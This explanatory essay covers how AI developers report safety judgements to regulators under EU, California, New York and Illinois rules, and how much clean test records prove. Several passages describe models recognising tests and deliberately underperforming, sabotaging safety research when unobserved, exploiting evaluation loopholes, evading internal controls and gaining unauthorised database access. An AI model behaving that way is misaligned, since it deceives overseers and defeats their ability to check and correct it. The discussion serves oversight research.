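# How AI developers should report safety judgements to regulators under uncertainty

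## Safety judgements and the bodies that rely on them

Companies that build the most capable AI models decide for themselves whether each model is safe enough to train, use internally and release. A safety judgement is the developer's conclusion about whether the risk of one of these steps is acceptable. Public bodies have to rely on these judgements because the developer holds most of the evidence and outsiders can check only part of it. Here, "overseer" means any public body that has to rely on them, whether a regulator, a legislative committee or a state institute that tests models.

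Developers used to report their safety judgements mostly by choice, but several jurisdictions now require it by law. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), a think-tank comparison of nine laws, bills and voluntary codes, found the same four duties in all of them: writing a safety framework, assessing a model's risks, reducing those risks, and publishing the framework, sometimes in redacted form.

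### From test results to a release

In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity under its safety framework. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which capabilities it tests for and what it will do when a model has them. OpenAI's *Safety overview* explains that a model at the Critical level, given the right tools and access, can find unknown security flaws and develop new ways to exploit them across many well-protected systems, with nobody guiding each step.

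OpenAI tested Astra, concluded that it met the threshold, and prepared for harm that the ability could cause, either through people misusing the model or through the model taking harmful actions that nobody had asked for. The company isolated its development systems more strictly and encrypted the model's saved copies. It also planned to give access for advanced cybersecurity work first to a group of testers, and later to more users doing defensive work.

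The people who run the tests do not make the decision. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, the company's leadership decides, and a committee of the board oversees the process. An overseer then receives a safety report, which applies the framework to one model or period. OpenAI calls it a system card; other companies and laws call it a model report, risk report or transparency report. The overseer sees only what remains after staff have chosen which tests to run, which results matter and what to include.

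The judgement has five parts, and the Astra release shows each of them. The claim depends on the assumptions in the table, whether or not the developer writes them down.

| Part | In the release of GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|
| Claim | With the new protections in place, the risk of a broad release is acceptable. |
| Evidence | Tests of the model's hacking ability, and tests of the protections. |
| Assumptions | The tests drew out the model's full ability; the protections hold against determined users; people with wider access use it as agreed. |
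| Remaining doubt | The risks that OpenAI promised, before the release, to be open about. |
| Decision | Release broadly, and restrict the most advanced cybersecurity functions. |

The release went ahead despite a finding of "Critical". That finding describes what the model can do, but the rest of the safety argument depends on the protections, so an overseer who checks only the capability tests misses the more important half. A safety case is meant to make both parts of the argument clear. It is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use, and it spells out each step from the evidence to the claim so that a critic can challenge a particular step. A safety report can include many test results without spelling out those steps.

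Judgements about training and internal use follow the same pattern with less publicity. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic moved the start of training for its next model from November 2026 to January 2027 because it had raised the safety and security standards it wanted to meet first. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in a blog post that no incident had prompted the delay and that the company had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Both statements may well be true, but readers of the post cannot test either.

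### The overseers and what they can compel

Powers differ a great deal from one overseer to the next.

- The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, applies the EU AI Act to general-purpose models; under that Act the Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and require a developer to reduce its risks or withdraw it.
- California's Office of Emergency Services receives what S.B. 53, the state's 2025 frontier AI law, obliges developers to send: incident reports and, according to the California Legislature's digest of the bill, summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from a company's internal use of its models.
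- New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes a new office in the Department of Financial Services with power to make rules under it; Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* adds that the office will also oversee enforcement.
- Illinois, under S.B. 315, can hold developers to a duty that California and New York dropped from their bills, which is to bring in a third-party evaluator.
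- Committees of the US Congress can subpoena documents and witnesses, but they cannot order a developer to change or withdraw a model.
- The UK AI Security Institute can compel nothing, and tests models that developers agree to share with it.

California's law is less demanding than the list may suggest. An analysis by the California State Assembly noted that the bill set no particular standards for the disclosures. Developers must explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks, defined there as risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. According to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, the Office of Emergency Services must report to the Legislature every year, starting on 1 January 2027, on the incidents it has reviewed.

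The federal position in the United States is less clear. An executive order of June 2026 created a voluntary scheme under which companies give the government access to models before release, and a small testing centre in the Commerce Department has agreements with five developers, according to CSIS. The White House finalised its testing framework in August but had not published it when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* appeared in September. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) write in *The strongest AI bills yet* that a Senate bill requiring approval before release would in effect formalise what the administration already does. That is hard to reconcile with an officially voluntary scheme, and outsiders cannot determine whether approval is already required in practice while the framework remains unpublished.

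More supervision is planned, again without a statute. Companies that signed a White House accord in September have agreed to set up internal teams and hire outside auditors by the end of 2026. iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026) reported that an independent committee is due to meet by 31 January 2027 to review their compliance.

### Access, expertise and time

The first problem for overseers is that they lack access to much of the evidence. Developers know what data they trained on, what safety problems arose during development and how the model did on internal tests, but they keep much of this inside the company. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls this an information asymmetry. Some secrecy has good reasons, such as protecting intellectual property or keeping a model secure, but secrecy can also hide bad practice, and outsiders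 can't tell which they are seeing. Outsiders also can't rebuild the evidence themselves, because training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars and leading companies have internal systems more capable than any the public can use.

Regulators in other industries have addressed this problem with stronger rights of access. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) gives the examples of aviation authorities, which may carry out sweeping inspections of new aircraft technology, and financial regulators, which have privileged access to new products. It also lists what a government body needs to make good use of a developer's reports: the ability to keep secrets, understand the material, and act on it independently.

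Few overseers have all four. The UK institute has the technical staff but no legal powers. California's receiving office is backed by a statute but mainly handles emergencies. The American testing centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, has $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British budget, according to AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. It has no permanent head and has stopped publishing its research. Two former officials told AP that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Some people quoted in the article thought this could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money, while others feared that officials would mute its findings. The second possibility matters to a developer deciding how candid to be, because candour is less useful when the recipient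 may be unable to act on it.

Third, overseers are short of time. Bengio and colleagues observe that AI capabilities improve from month to month, while major legislation takes years. OpenAI followed Astra with GPT-6.2 Astra by early December. The draft SAFE AI Act, one of the federal bills now before Congress, would put government evaluators inside AI companies, but Hashim and colleagues note that most of its measures would start only after 18 months. If an overseer needs six months to study a safety report, the developer will often have replaced the model by then.

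### Doubts about the model, its use and its successors

More access would reduce only some doubts, because developers are uncertain too. It helps to ask what a given doubt is about.

Some doubts concern what the model can do. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz notes that the biology results in GPT-6.2 Astra's system card are mixed. The model did slightly worse than its predecessor on one group of OpenAI's own tests. Of two outside evaluators, Sequitur Research found large improvements and SecureBio found both gains and losses. Mowshowitz suspects that the model recognised it was being tested and held back. Differences between the tests could also explain the pattern. But according to the card, the model showed more signs of such awareness than GPT-6 Astra did, so an overseer cannot assume that the lower scores show the model's full ability.

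Other doubts concern how a model is used, and laboratory testing cannot remove them. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the safety of a knife from the safety of a knife on a playground. Bengio and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers tuned language models to sound warm. The tuned models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, while their benchmark scores barely changed. A developer could have reported those scores honestly and still misled people about the risk.

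Developers also make safety judgements about models that do not exist yet. In February 2025, Anthropic wrote of a "substantial probability" that its next model would need stronger safeguards against helping people make weapons of mass destruction. In May, it added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them. Bommasani and colleagues quote both statements. The first was a forecast, while the second explained a decision made under uncertainty about an existing model. That decision does not mean that Anthropic had found the dangerous ability. An overseer could misjudge the danger in either direction by reading "could not rule out" as "has" or as "probably not".

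### "Trust but verify" and the evidence dilemma

In September 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed S.B. 1047, a stricter predecessor of the present law, and asked three academic and policy leaders for advice. The resulting report, published in June 2025, proposed a "trust but verify" approach to supervising companies that know more about their systems than the government does. Governments would draw on the companies' expertise and require them to publish information about their systems, and would set up ways to check the claims independently. These checks would include third-party evaluation, protection for whistleblowers, and a system for reporting harm after release.

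The case for the second half of the phrase is largely historical. Tobacco and oil companies had evidence that their products were harmful and misrepresented it while policy was taking shape. Bommasani and colleagues are careful not to accuse AI companies of the same motives. The argument holds without that accusation, because even an honest company has a conflict of interest when it assesses its own product.

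The report also addresses what the first *International AI Safety Report* called the evidence dilemma. If governments act early on thin evidence, their measures may prove useless or unnecessary. If they wait for strong evidence, harm may occur first, and a sudden jump in capability could make it too late to respond. Several rules, for example, apply only to models trained with more than a certain amount of computation. Bengio and colleagues think such thresholds may become less effective because developers have since learned to get more out of a model by using more computation when it runs. Risks can also become real while governments wait. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the year after S.B. 53 passed, models found and exploited unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases, risks that had previously been hypothetical.

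Compulsory reporting is attractive because it commits the government to little if the danger proves small and produces the evidence for stronger rules if the danger is real. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues defend S.B. 53 on this ground. The law's weakness is that it relies much more on trust than on verification. In July 2025 legislators added a duty to retain a third-party evaluator, but they removed it from the final text, so a developer in California need only disclose whether it used one. The law's defenders accept that the state must strengthen its capacity for evaluation and ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

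Some members of Congress have concluded that reporting is not enough. Hashim and colleagues count three serious federal bills, all of which would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. None had become law by 4 December 2026. Even a regulator with that power would depend on what developers tell it, and the information travels by a handful of channels:

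- the published safety framework, which sets out in advance what the developer will test and how it will respond;
- the safety report on a particular model or period;
- confidential summaries of risk from models in internal use;
- notices of incidents;
- answers to requests for information, testimony at hearings, and private briefings;
- findings of external reviewers, among them state institutes that test models before release;
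- disclosures by employees under whistleblower protection.

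## What an overseer can and cannot check

Developers make several kinds of claims through these channels, and some are far easier for an outsider to check than others. The table lists them roughly from easiest to hardest to check.

| Claim | How an outsider can check it | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| The developer followed a procedure. | Read dated records and question the staff who did the work. | Whether the procedure was any good. |
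| The model has a certain ability. | Watch the model use it, or repeat the test. | How much further the ability goes. |
| A safeguard holds. | Attack it. | Attacks that nobody has tried. |
| The model lacks an ability or tendency. | Look hard for it and find nothing. | Whether a better test would have found it. |
| A catastrophe is unlikely. | Go through the argument and its numbers step by step. | Whatever the argument leaves out. |

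A developer can use records to prove that it ran every test in its safety framework, provided the overseer has a right to see them. One demonstration can settle whether a model has an ability. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculates that if a test gives a false alarm 5% of the time, a harmful output that testers can reproduce multiplies the odds that the model is capable of it by 20. A test that finds nothing hardly changes those odds when the output is rare.

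An overseer can partly check a claim that a safeguard works. One successful attack disproves it, but a run of failed attacks supports it only against attackers about as skilled as those who tried.

### Why absence claims are hardest

An absence claim is a claim that a model lacks a dangerous ability or tendency. When testers find no sign of the ability or tendency, an overseer cannot tell from the test record whether the model lacks it, the testers missed the prompts, tools or extra training that would have drawn it out, or the model recognised the test and behaved differently.

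A model that hides a property whenever it is under test will pass any number of behavioural tests, so adding more tests of the same kind doesn't help. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) builds its case on this point. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often tell tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous abilities could go undetected before release.

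The UK AI Security Institute tested whether models would sabotage safety research. Its *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) treats the results as some evidence that they would not, and lists what the tests could have missed. A model might sabotage research only when highly confident that nobody would catch it, or only after a trigger that the testers did not try. The institute made the test environment realistic enough to remove most clues that it was a test, but the tasks themselves could still reveal this. Reviewers of a Google DeepMind safety case raised a similar objection in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026). They argued that if a model may have held back, its scores show only what it can do at least.

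According to *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026), a well-designed test can support an upper limit on how often a model misbehaves under the conditions tested. A developer can defend the statement "our testers did not get this model to do X with these tools in this much time", but needs a further argument to claim that the model cannot do X.

### The audit gap

Seth and Sankarapu ask how much access an outsider would need to check the claims that AI laws and codes call for. They use a scale of five levels:

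- behavioural access, where the outsider sends the model prompts and reads its outputs;
- "outside-the-box" access, which adds documents such as system cards and summaries of the training data;
- grey-box access, which adds a partial view of the model's internal workings, usually under a confidentiality agreement or in a secure computing environment;
- white-box access to the full model, its training data and the training process;
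- state-embedded access, where a state body checks the model under its own legal powers.

The audit gap is the distance on this scale between the level of access implied by the evidence a law accepts and the highest level that independent evaluators can currently get. For the second level, Seth and Sankarapu used the access that the UK institute and three private evaluators, METR, Apollo Research and FAR.AI, routinely received under voluntary agreements in 2024 and 2025, excluding one-off arrangements.

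A review of 21 instruments covered binding laws, voluntary codes, a vetoed bill and the developers' own frameworks. For each, it recorded what the instrument requires, what must be true of a model for that requirement to make sense, what evidence is accepted, and what access evaluators would need to get that evidence. Green means that evaluators can already do the checking, amber that they could with better access arrangements, and red that they do not have the necessary access at any scale. Sixteen instruments were amber. Three were red: a group of articles in the EU AI Act that includes the one on human oversight, California's S.B. 53, and its vetoed predecessor S.B. 1047. Singapore's testing scheme, AI Verify, was part green and part amber, and a UN resolution was not given a colour.

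These counts deserve little weight. The two researchers checked only four of the 21 instruments against the legal text and relied on secondary sources and official summaries for the rest. They also refer to four red rows in their discussion, but their table has three, apparently because they counted S.B. 1047 twice.

The table records that S.B. 53 accepts behavioural tests and documents as evidence, which are at the bottom of the scale. The law gets a red mark because Seth and Sankarapu think it also requires developers to show that their models have no hidden objectives and to bound the risk of losing control. But a developer can meet the law's duty of disclosure without claiming that its model has no hidden objectives. Seth and Sankarapu partly concede this by separating legal compliance from whether anyone can check the underlying claim, and by accepting that legislators may have deliberately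 chosen to regulate procedures instead of outcomes.

The argument about hidden properties does not depend on the coding, and it applies whenever a developer offers clean test results as proof that a model has no dangerous tendency.

### Where behavioural tests are enough

Behavioural tests can verify many narrower safety claims, such as that a model has an ability, that it withstands a specified set of inputs, or that its bias on a given measure stays within a stated range. Seth and Sankarapu agree, and they call Singapore's scheme the best positive example in their set. Under it, companies run a standard set of tests and fill in a questionnaire, and third parties can repeat the tests with only ordinary access to the model.

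Some defenders of testing point out that aviation and medical regulators also work with probabilities, and argue that a careful safety case built on good tests could serve AI regulators in the same way. Seth and Sankarapu reply that engineers understand failures in aircraft and medical devices much better than anyone understands failures in AI models, and that physics and chemistry limit what an aircraft or a device can do.

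Seth and Sankarapu's own remedy is to look inside the model. In one set of experiments they cite, researchers trained a simple classifier on a model's internal activity to spot deceptive answers. It caught 95–99% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. These are strong results, but the researchers had access to the model's internals, which outside evaluators usually lack. A developer could also train a model's internals to pass the classifier without making the model any safer. Seth and Sankarapu acknowledge this risk and propose combining three kinds of internal evidence, so that the judgement doesn't depend on any one of them.

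### What a clean test record shows

Suppose a model fails a safety test with probability p on each trial. If the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance of happening:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is about 3/n.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. *CORE-RL* (2026), a paper on testing automated control systems, gives the general formula and an example with looser requirements, in which about 45 clean trials are enough to show with 90% confidence that a failure rate is below 5%.

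| Clean trials | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | about 10% |
| 300 | about 1% |
| 3,000 | about 1 in 1,000 |
| 30,000 | about 1 in 10,000 |

A run of 300 trials without a failure shows only that the failure rate is probably below 1%. If users then send a million requests of the same kind, nearly 10,000 could still fail. A tester who sees one failure needs about 470 trials in total to support the same 1% bound.

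An overseer can check for common harms with a few hundred test prompts. Kaur examines how well AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful prompts, distinguishes a riskier model from one that fails half as often. If the riskier model fails 1% of the time, a run with no failures cuts the odds that the tested model is the riskier one by a factor of about 14. If it fails once in 1,000 prompts, the same result multiplies those odds by only 0.77, which is almost no evidence. If it fails less than about 1.4 times in 100,000, even 100,000 trials without a failure would not halve the odds. Kaur concludes that current benchmarks work for frequent harms but fall short by several orders of magnitude for rare, catastrophic ones. She does not claim to know which real dangers are that rare, since nobody has measured most of the rates.

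Software engineers have faced this problem with aircraft systems, some of which must have no more than about a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) calculates how long engineers would have to test such a system before they could expect to see one failure. They would need more than 1.1 million years with one copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

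Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar result by a different argument. An observer who starts with no opinion and sees a program run for 1,000 hours without failing should give it a 50% chance of running for another 1,000. To get the same assurance for a billion hours from test evidence alone, the observer would have to watch it run for a billion hours without failing. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and only further failure-free running can show that it did not. AI developers face the same problem because they often retrain a model after it does badly on a safety test, and the clean trials from before the retraining are then weak evidence about the new version.

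### Why safety tests rarely meet the conditions

The 3/n rule assumes that trials are independent and that they represent real use. Safety tests usually break both conditions.

If a developer writes 300 scenarios and rewords each one 100 times, it has 30,000 prompts. But if the model treats all versions of a scenario alike, the developer learns only about as much as it would from 300 trials, and the bound is 1%, not 0.01%. The reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case judged that its eleven tests of situational awareness amounted to about three distinct ones. Trials are even less independent when a model recognises tests, because a single decision to behave well can determine the result of every trial.

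Representative testing is difficult because people who want to misuse a model look for prompts that work, rather than picking them at random, and share the ones they find. Littlewood and Strigini noted that even ordinary software has no single reliability, because the same operating system fails much more often at some sites than at others. A new AI model may have uses that nobody has thought of yet, so a developer can't draw a representative sample of its uses before release.

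Better statistics can solve part of the problem. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) sets an upper limit on the chance that the next session will show a kind of failure testers have not yet seen. Its methods count the kinds of failure seen exactly once, because many of these suggest that others remain unseen. The paper tests its method on sessions drawn at random from a fixed collection of 4,961, where the true answer is known, but a developer about to release a model has no such collection of its future use.

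Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, observed that computing power now let engineers simulate very long tests cheaply, and that doubts about the test itself had become more important than its length. One such doubt is whether the program that marks each answer as a pass or a failure does so correctly. AI developers often use another model for this job. A safety report that gives the number of trials but not how the developer marked them leaves out a large part of the uncertainty.

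### What one pass should do to an overseer's opinion

An overseer can use Bayes' rule to combine a test result with what they believed before. Suppose the overseer starts with a 10% chance that a model is unsafe, a figure that could come from a good track record. Littlewood and Strigini put the chance that a method will succeed again after n successes in a row at (n + 1)/(n + 2), for an observer who begins with no opinion. Eight safe releases would therefore leave a 10% chance that the next one is unsafe. Littlewood and Strigini thought the formula was probably too optimistic, because a new product is rarely similar enough to the old ones.

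Suppose 10% of models are unsafe, and that safe models pass a certain test 95% of the time and unsafe models pass it 50% of the time. Of 1,000 models, 100 are unsafe, and 50 of those pass. The other 900 are safe, and 855 of those pass. So 50 of the 905 models that pass are unsafe, which is about 5.5%. A pass therefore roughly halves the probability that a model is unsafe. A failure raises it to about 53%, since 50 unsafe models and 45 safe ones fail.

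The 95% is fairly easy to estimate if developers have models that they are confident are safe. The 50% is much harder, because it describes how often the test misses the very thing that testers are trying to find. The answer depends heavily on it:

| Share of unsafe models that pass | Chance that a model is unsafe after one pass |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.2% |
| 50% | 5.5% |
| 90% | 9.5% |
| 95% | 10% |
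| 100% | 10.5% |

If unsafe models pass the test 95% of the time, as often as safe models do, a pass is no evidence of safety. If unsafe models pass 100% of the time, a pass is slight evidence that the model is unsafe. This could happen if unsafe models recognise the test and always behave well, while safe ones sometimes slip.

Suppose the overseer doesn't know how often an unsafe model passes the test and thinks 10% and 90% equally likely. The average is still 50%, so a single pass still leaves a 5.5% risk that the model is unsafe. If unsafe models really do pass half the time and the tests are independent, five passes reduce the risk to about 0.4%. If the overseer is unsure between 10% and 90%, five passes reduce it only to about 4%, because an unsafe model could easily pass all five if the true figure is 90%. More tests of the same kind don't remove that doubt.

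A test that better separates unsafe models from safe ones provides far more evidence than a longer test. Kaur gives the example of a procedure that draws harmful behaviour from 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. One clean result from it provides as much evidence as about 4,400 ordinary prompts aimed at a one-in-1,000 harm. If the procedure drew harmful behaviour from 90% of both, a clean result would provide no evidence. A developer that reports only how often its attacks succeed on unsafe models therefore omits the rate for safe models, which the overseer also needs.

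Researchers can estimate the missing figure by making models unsafe on purpose and counting how many of them the test catches. The estimate will be too favourable if deliberate flaws are easier to find than those that arise by accident in training.

### Claims that a catastrophe is unlikely

Some safety judgements go beyond a model's behaviour and put a very small probability on disaster. Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, shows how quickly a little doubt about the argument swamps the number it produces. Suppose 90% of newly certified airliner models have at most a one-in-10-million chance of an accident per flight, while the other 10% are much worse, at one in 100. A passenger on a new model, knowing nothing else, faces a risk of

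0.9 × 0.0000001 + 0.1 × 0.01, or about 1 in 1,000.

Suppose an AI developer claims a one-in-10-million risk and the overseer is 90% confident in the analysis. Almost all of the overall risk then comes from the 10% chance that the analysis is wrong, so the claimed figure hardly matters compared with how bad things would be in that case.

Strigini recommends "backup claims" for this reason. A developer might argue that even if its main analysis is wrong, separate facts keep the risk below 1 in 10,000. In the airliner example, an equally solid backup claim would lower the overall figure from about 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 100,000. For an AI model, the backup could be a monitoring system that limits harm even if the developer has misjudged what the model can do. A backup claim helps only if it does not fail for the same reason as the main argument.

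### "Declare and Justify"

All of these calculations depend on assumptions, and developers often leave them unstated. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, propose that regulators require developers to publish the assumptions behind their evaluations and justify each one, with outside experts reviewing the justifications. For tests of an existing model they list three:

- the evaluators have considered every relevant way in which the model could cause harm;
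- a model that fails the test tasks would also fail at the real dangerous task;
- the evaluators have drawn out the model's full abilities.

They add seven more assumptions for developers who use today's tests to predict what the next model can do. Two of these are that warning signs appear before the dangerous ability does, and that the gap between them is long enough for someone to notice and stop.

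Barnett and Thiergart think developers may be able to justify some of these assumptions for misuse by people. Evaluators can work with experts who know what attackers would try, and can give themselves better access than attackers will have, for example to a version of the model without safety training. But a model that causes harm on its own may find routes that no human would think of, and it may deliberately do badly on evaluations. They see no current way to justify the claim that evaluators have drawn out everything such a model can do.

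Barnett and Thiergart want regulators to be able to stop development when a developer's justifications are inadequate, and they say that some of these justifications do not exist. Taken literally, their proposal therefore requires a halt. For a developer whose case against autonomous harm rests on evaluations, this is close to a ban until the science improves. Readers who find that too strict may still like the disclosure half of the proposal, but disclosure alone is a much weaker rule.

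Disclosure alone has some use. If a developer admits that it cannot justify an assumption, the overseer knows not to draw conclusions from the test results about anything beyond the tests. The admission also shows where outside testers should spend their time, and it may lead the developer to an argument that does not need the assumption. OpenAI's case for releasing GPT-6 Astra was such an argument, because it relied on protections, which outsiders can attack. This kind of argument is less reassuring when the danger comes from the model itself, because the protections must then hold against a model whose full abilities nobody has measured.

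A list of assumptions can also become boilerplate that most developers could copy into every safety report, and an overseer would learn nothing new from it. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026), which develops statistical guarantees for AI agents on multi-step tasks, warns that its guarantees hold only under assumptions that audits do not test, and that the numbers can change substantially when the assumptions do. A useful declaration would therefore show how much the conclusion changes if an assumption is wrong. In the example above, the developer would report its estimate of how often unsafe models pass the test, explain where the estimate came from, and give the resulting risk for pass rates of 50% and 90%.

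## What a written safety report must contain

The EU asks developers to explain why they consider a model's risk acceptable, while California asks only for summaries of what they assessed and found. A regulator can therefore use the European report to challenge the reasoning behind a release, but the Californian one mostly gives the result.

### The EU Model Report

The EU AI Act imposes general duties on developers of the most powerful general-purpose models, and a voluntary Code of Practice sets out one way to meet them. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for company staff, lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI among the companies covered by the Code's safety chapter. A company that declines to sign the Code, as Meta did, must show by other means that it complies with the Act, and can expect more demands for information.

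The chapter, available in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, calls the safety report a Model Report. It must contain:

- a description of the model, including how the developer built it, what it can do, how people use it, which versions exist and which principles it should follow;
- the reasons for proceeding, which means a detailed justification for accepting the risk, the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail, and an account of how the company made the decision;
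- all test results that bear on the risks, with an explanation of how the developer ran and scored each test;
- at least five randomly chosen inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation;
- the safeguards and their limitations;
- any available reports by outside evaluators, or an explanation of why none took part;
- an outline of how the developer plans to improve the model over the next six months, and how later versions may differ.

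The random samples let the AI Office check whether the developer marked the answers sensibly. Five samples are too few to estimate the error rate, but the office can ask for more. If the developer marked 10% of answers wrongly, there is a 59% chance (0.9^5) that five random samples would contain no marking errors.

The conditions under which the justification would fail are more valuable, because the developer has to write down in advance what would overturn its judgement. A developer might write that its justification fails if anyone outside the company becomes able to remove the model's safety training. The developer must update the report if one of its listed conditions comes true, if the model's abilities or use change materially, if there is a serious incident or near miss, or if better tests cast doubt on the old assessment. When the developer changes the model deliberately, it must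 finish the update before it puts the new version on the market. It must also update the reports on its most capable models at least every six months, unless a model has not changed or a stronger one will replace it within a month.

The developer must give the AI Office the report by the time the model goes on sale, but can release the model without waiting for a reply. If the office believes the developer is acting in good faith, it can accept the full report up to 15 business days late, provided the developer first submits an interim version with its reasons for proceeding. The office may therefore not see the full test results until three weeks after the public starts using the model.

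Developers also set their own standard for acceptable risk. The Code requires them to define measurable levels of risk, include at least one level that the model has not reached, and leave a safety margin for errors such as tests that underestimate a model's abilities. They must also estimate when their models will reach the next level. But they may describe the risk itself with a word such as "moderate", which can mean quite different things at two companies.

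### California's three documents

S.B. 53 covers the same subject in a safety framework, a transparency report for each new model, and a periodic summary of risks from internal use. The law puts the heaviest duties on "large" developers, which have annual revenue above $500 million and have trained, or started training, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

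A large developer's framework must describe its approach to ten subjects. These include the thresholds it uses to recognise dangerous abilities, its safeguards, its use of third parties, the security of unreleased models, and the risk that a model in internal use gets around the company's controls. The law lets the developer decide what each approach is, but the developer must then follow it. Kodama and Chen point out that a developer that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation.

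Every frontier developer's transparency report must state the model's release date, languages, output types, intended uses and restrictions, and give a website and a way to contact the developer. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, the extent to which third-party evaluators took part, and the other steps they took under the framework. Developers can put all this in a system card.

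A developer could apparently meet the duty to summarise its assessments by writing that it tested whether the model could help with biological weapons, that the model stayed below the company's threshold, and that one outside evaluator took part. A reader could not tell from this how close the model came to the threshold, why the company set it there, or what would change the company's judgement. Good system cards contain much more, but the developer decides how much to include.

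The third document is a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use of a large developer's models. The developer must send it to the Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on another reasonable schedule if it tells the office in writing.

### New York and Illinois

New York and Illinois have copied most of this. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three state laws as sharing one template, with closely matching definitions and thresholds. The New York column below follows the New York State Assembly's amending bill (2026). The Illinois entries draw on four summaries of the Act that the governor signed in July: Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing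 State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* and Illinois Senate Republicans' *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026).

| | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, S.B. 315 |
|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| Safety framework | Published; covers California's ten subjects "in detail" | Published |
| Report on each model | Same contents as in California | Closely follows California |
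| Risk from internal use | Summary every three months, or on another schedule that the state agrees to | Regular summaries |
| Who receives the summaries | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security |
| Registration | Statement of owners and contacts, renewed at least every two years | Disclosure statement |
| Main addition | Power to create further reporting duties by rule | Independent audit |

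New York's wording differs from California's in two ways that could matter in practice. A developer in California can set a different schedule for its internal-use summaries by notifying the state, but in New York the office must agree to it. New York's office can also add reporting duties without a new law, for instance by requiring developers to send it their frameworks or more information after an incident. It can therefore ask for better summaries if they contain too little detail, provided it has staff who recognise the problem.

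### What the public sees

The EU gives its regulator much more information than it gives the public. California makes most of the information it requires public, and its officials may see little more about a released model than the public does.

| Document | Public | Regulator |
|---|---|---|
| EU framework | A summary, where needed to assess or reduce the risk | Full text, within five business days of approval inside the company |
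| EU Model Report | A summary, on the same condition | Full text, except where national security law requires redactions |
| California framework and transparency report | Published, possibly with redactions | The published version |
| California summary of risk from internal use | Nothing | The summary |

In California a developer may make redactions that are necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the unredacted text for five years. The rule on redactions does not require it to send that text to the state. The internal-use summaries are exempt from California's public records law, and only officials who need to know may read them. New York's rules on redaction and public records are similar.

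Both approaches limit outside scrutiny. Independent researchers can find mistakes in a Californian report that state officials miss, but only in the parts that the developer chose to include. The AI Office receives far more information, but may be the only outside body to read it. The experts who led the drafting of the EU chapter recognised this problem and backed a proposal to expand the office's AI safety unit to 100 people. They also urged the Commission to recruit technical staff as the UK institute does, with higher pay and much faster hiring.

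### What a safety case adds to test results

In its simplest form, a safety case has four parts, as in this invented example:

- Claim: offering this model through the company's own service does not materially help anyone make a biological weapon.
- Argument: the model could help, but a filter blocks the answers that an attacker would need.
- Evidence: 20 specialists spent 500 hours trying to get such answers past the filter, and all of them failed.
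- Defeater: an attacker could split a dangerous question into harmless-looking parts and send them from several accounts.

A list of results alone would make 500 hours of failed attacks sound reassuring. It would leave out the defeater, which is that each specialist worked from a single account, so the tests did not cover an attacker who splits a question across several accounts. The developer could test that attack, show that it can link related accounts, or limit its claim to attackers with one account. It could also release the model anyway and admit the doubt, and the overseer would then know which risk the company had accepted.

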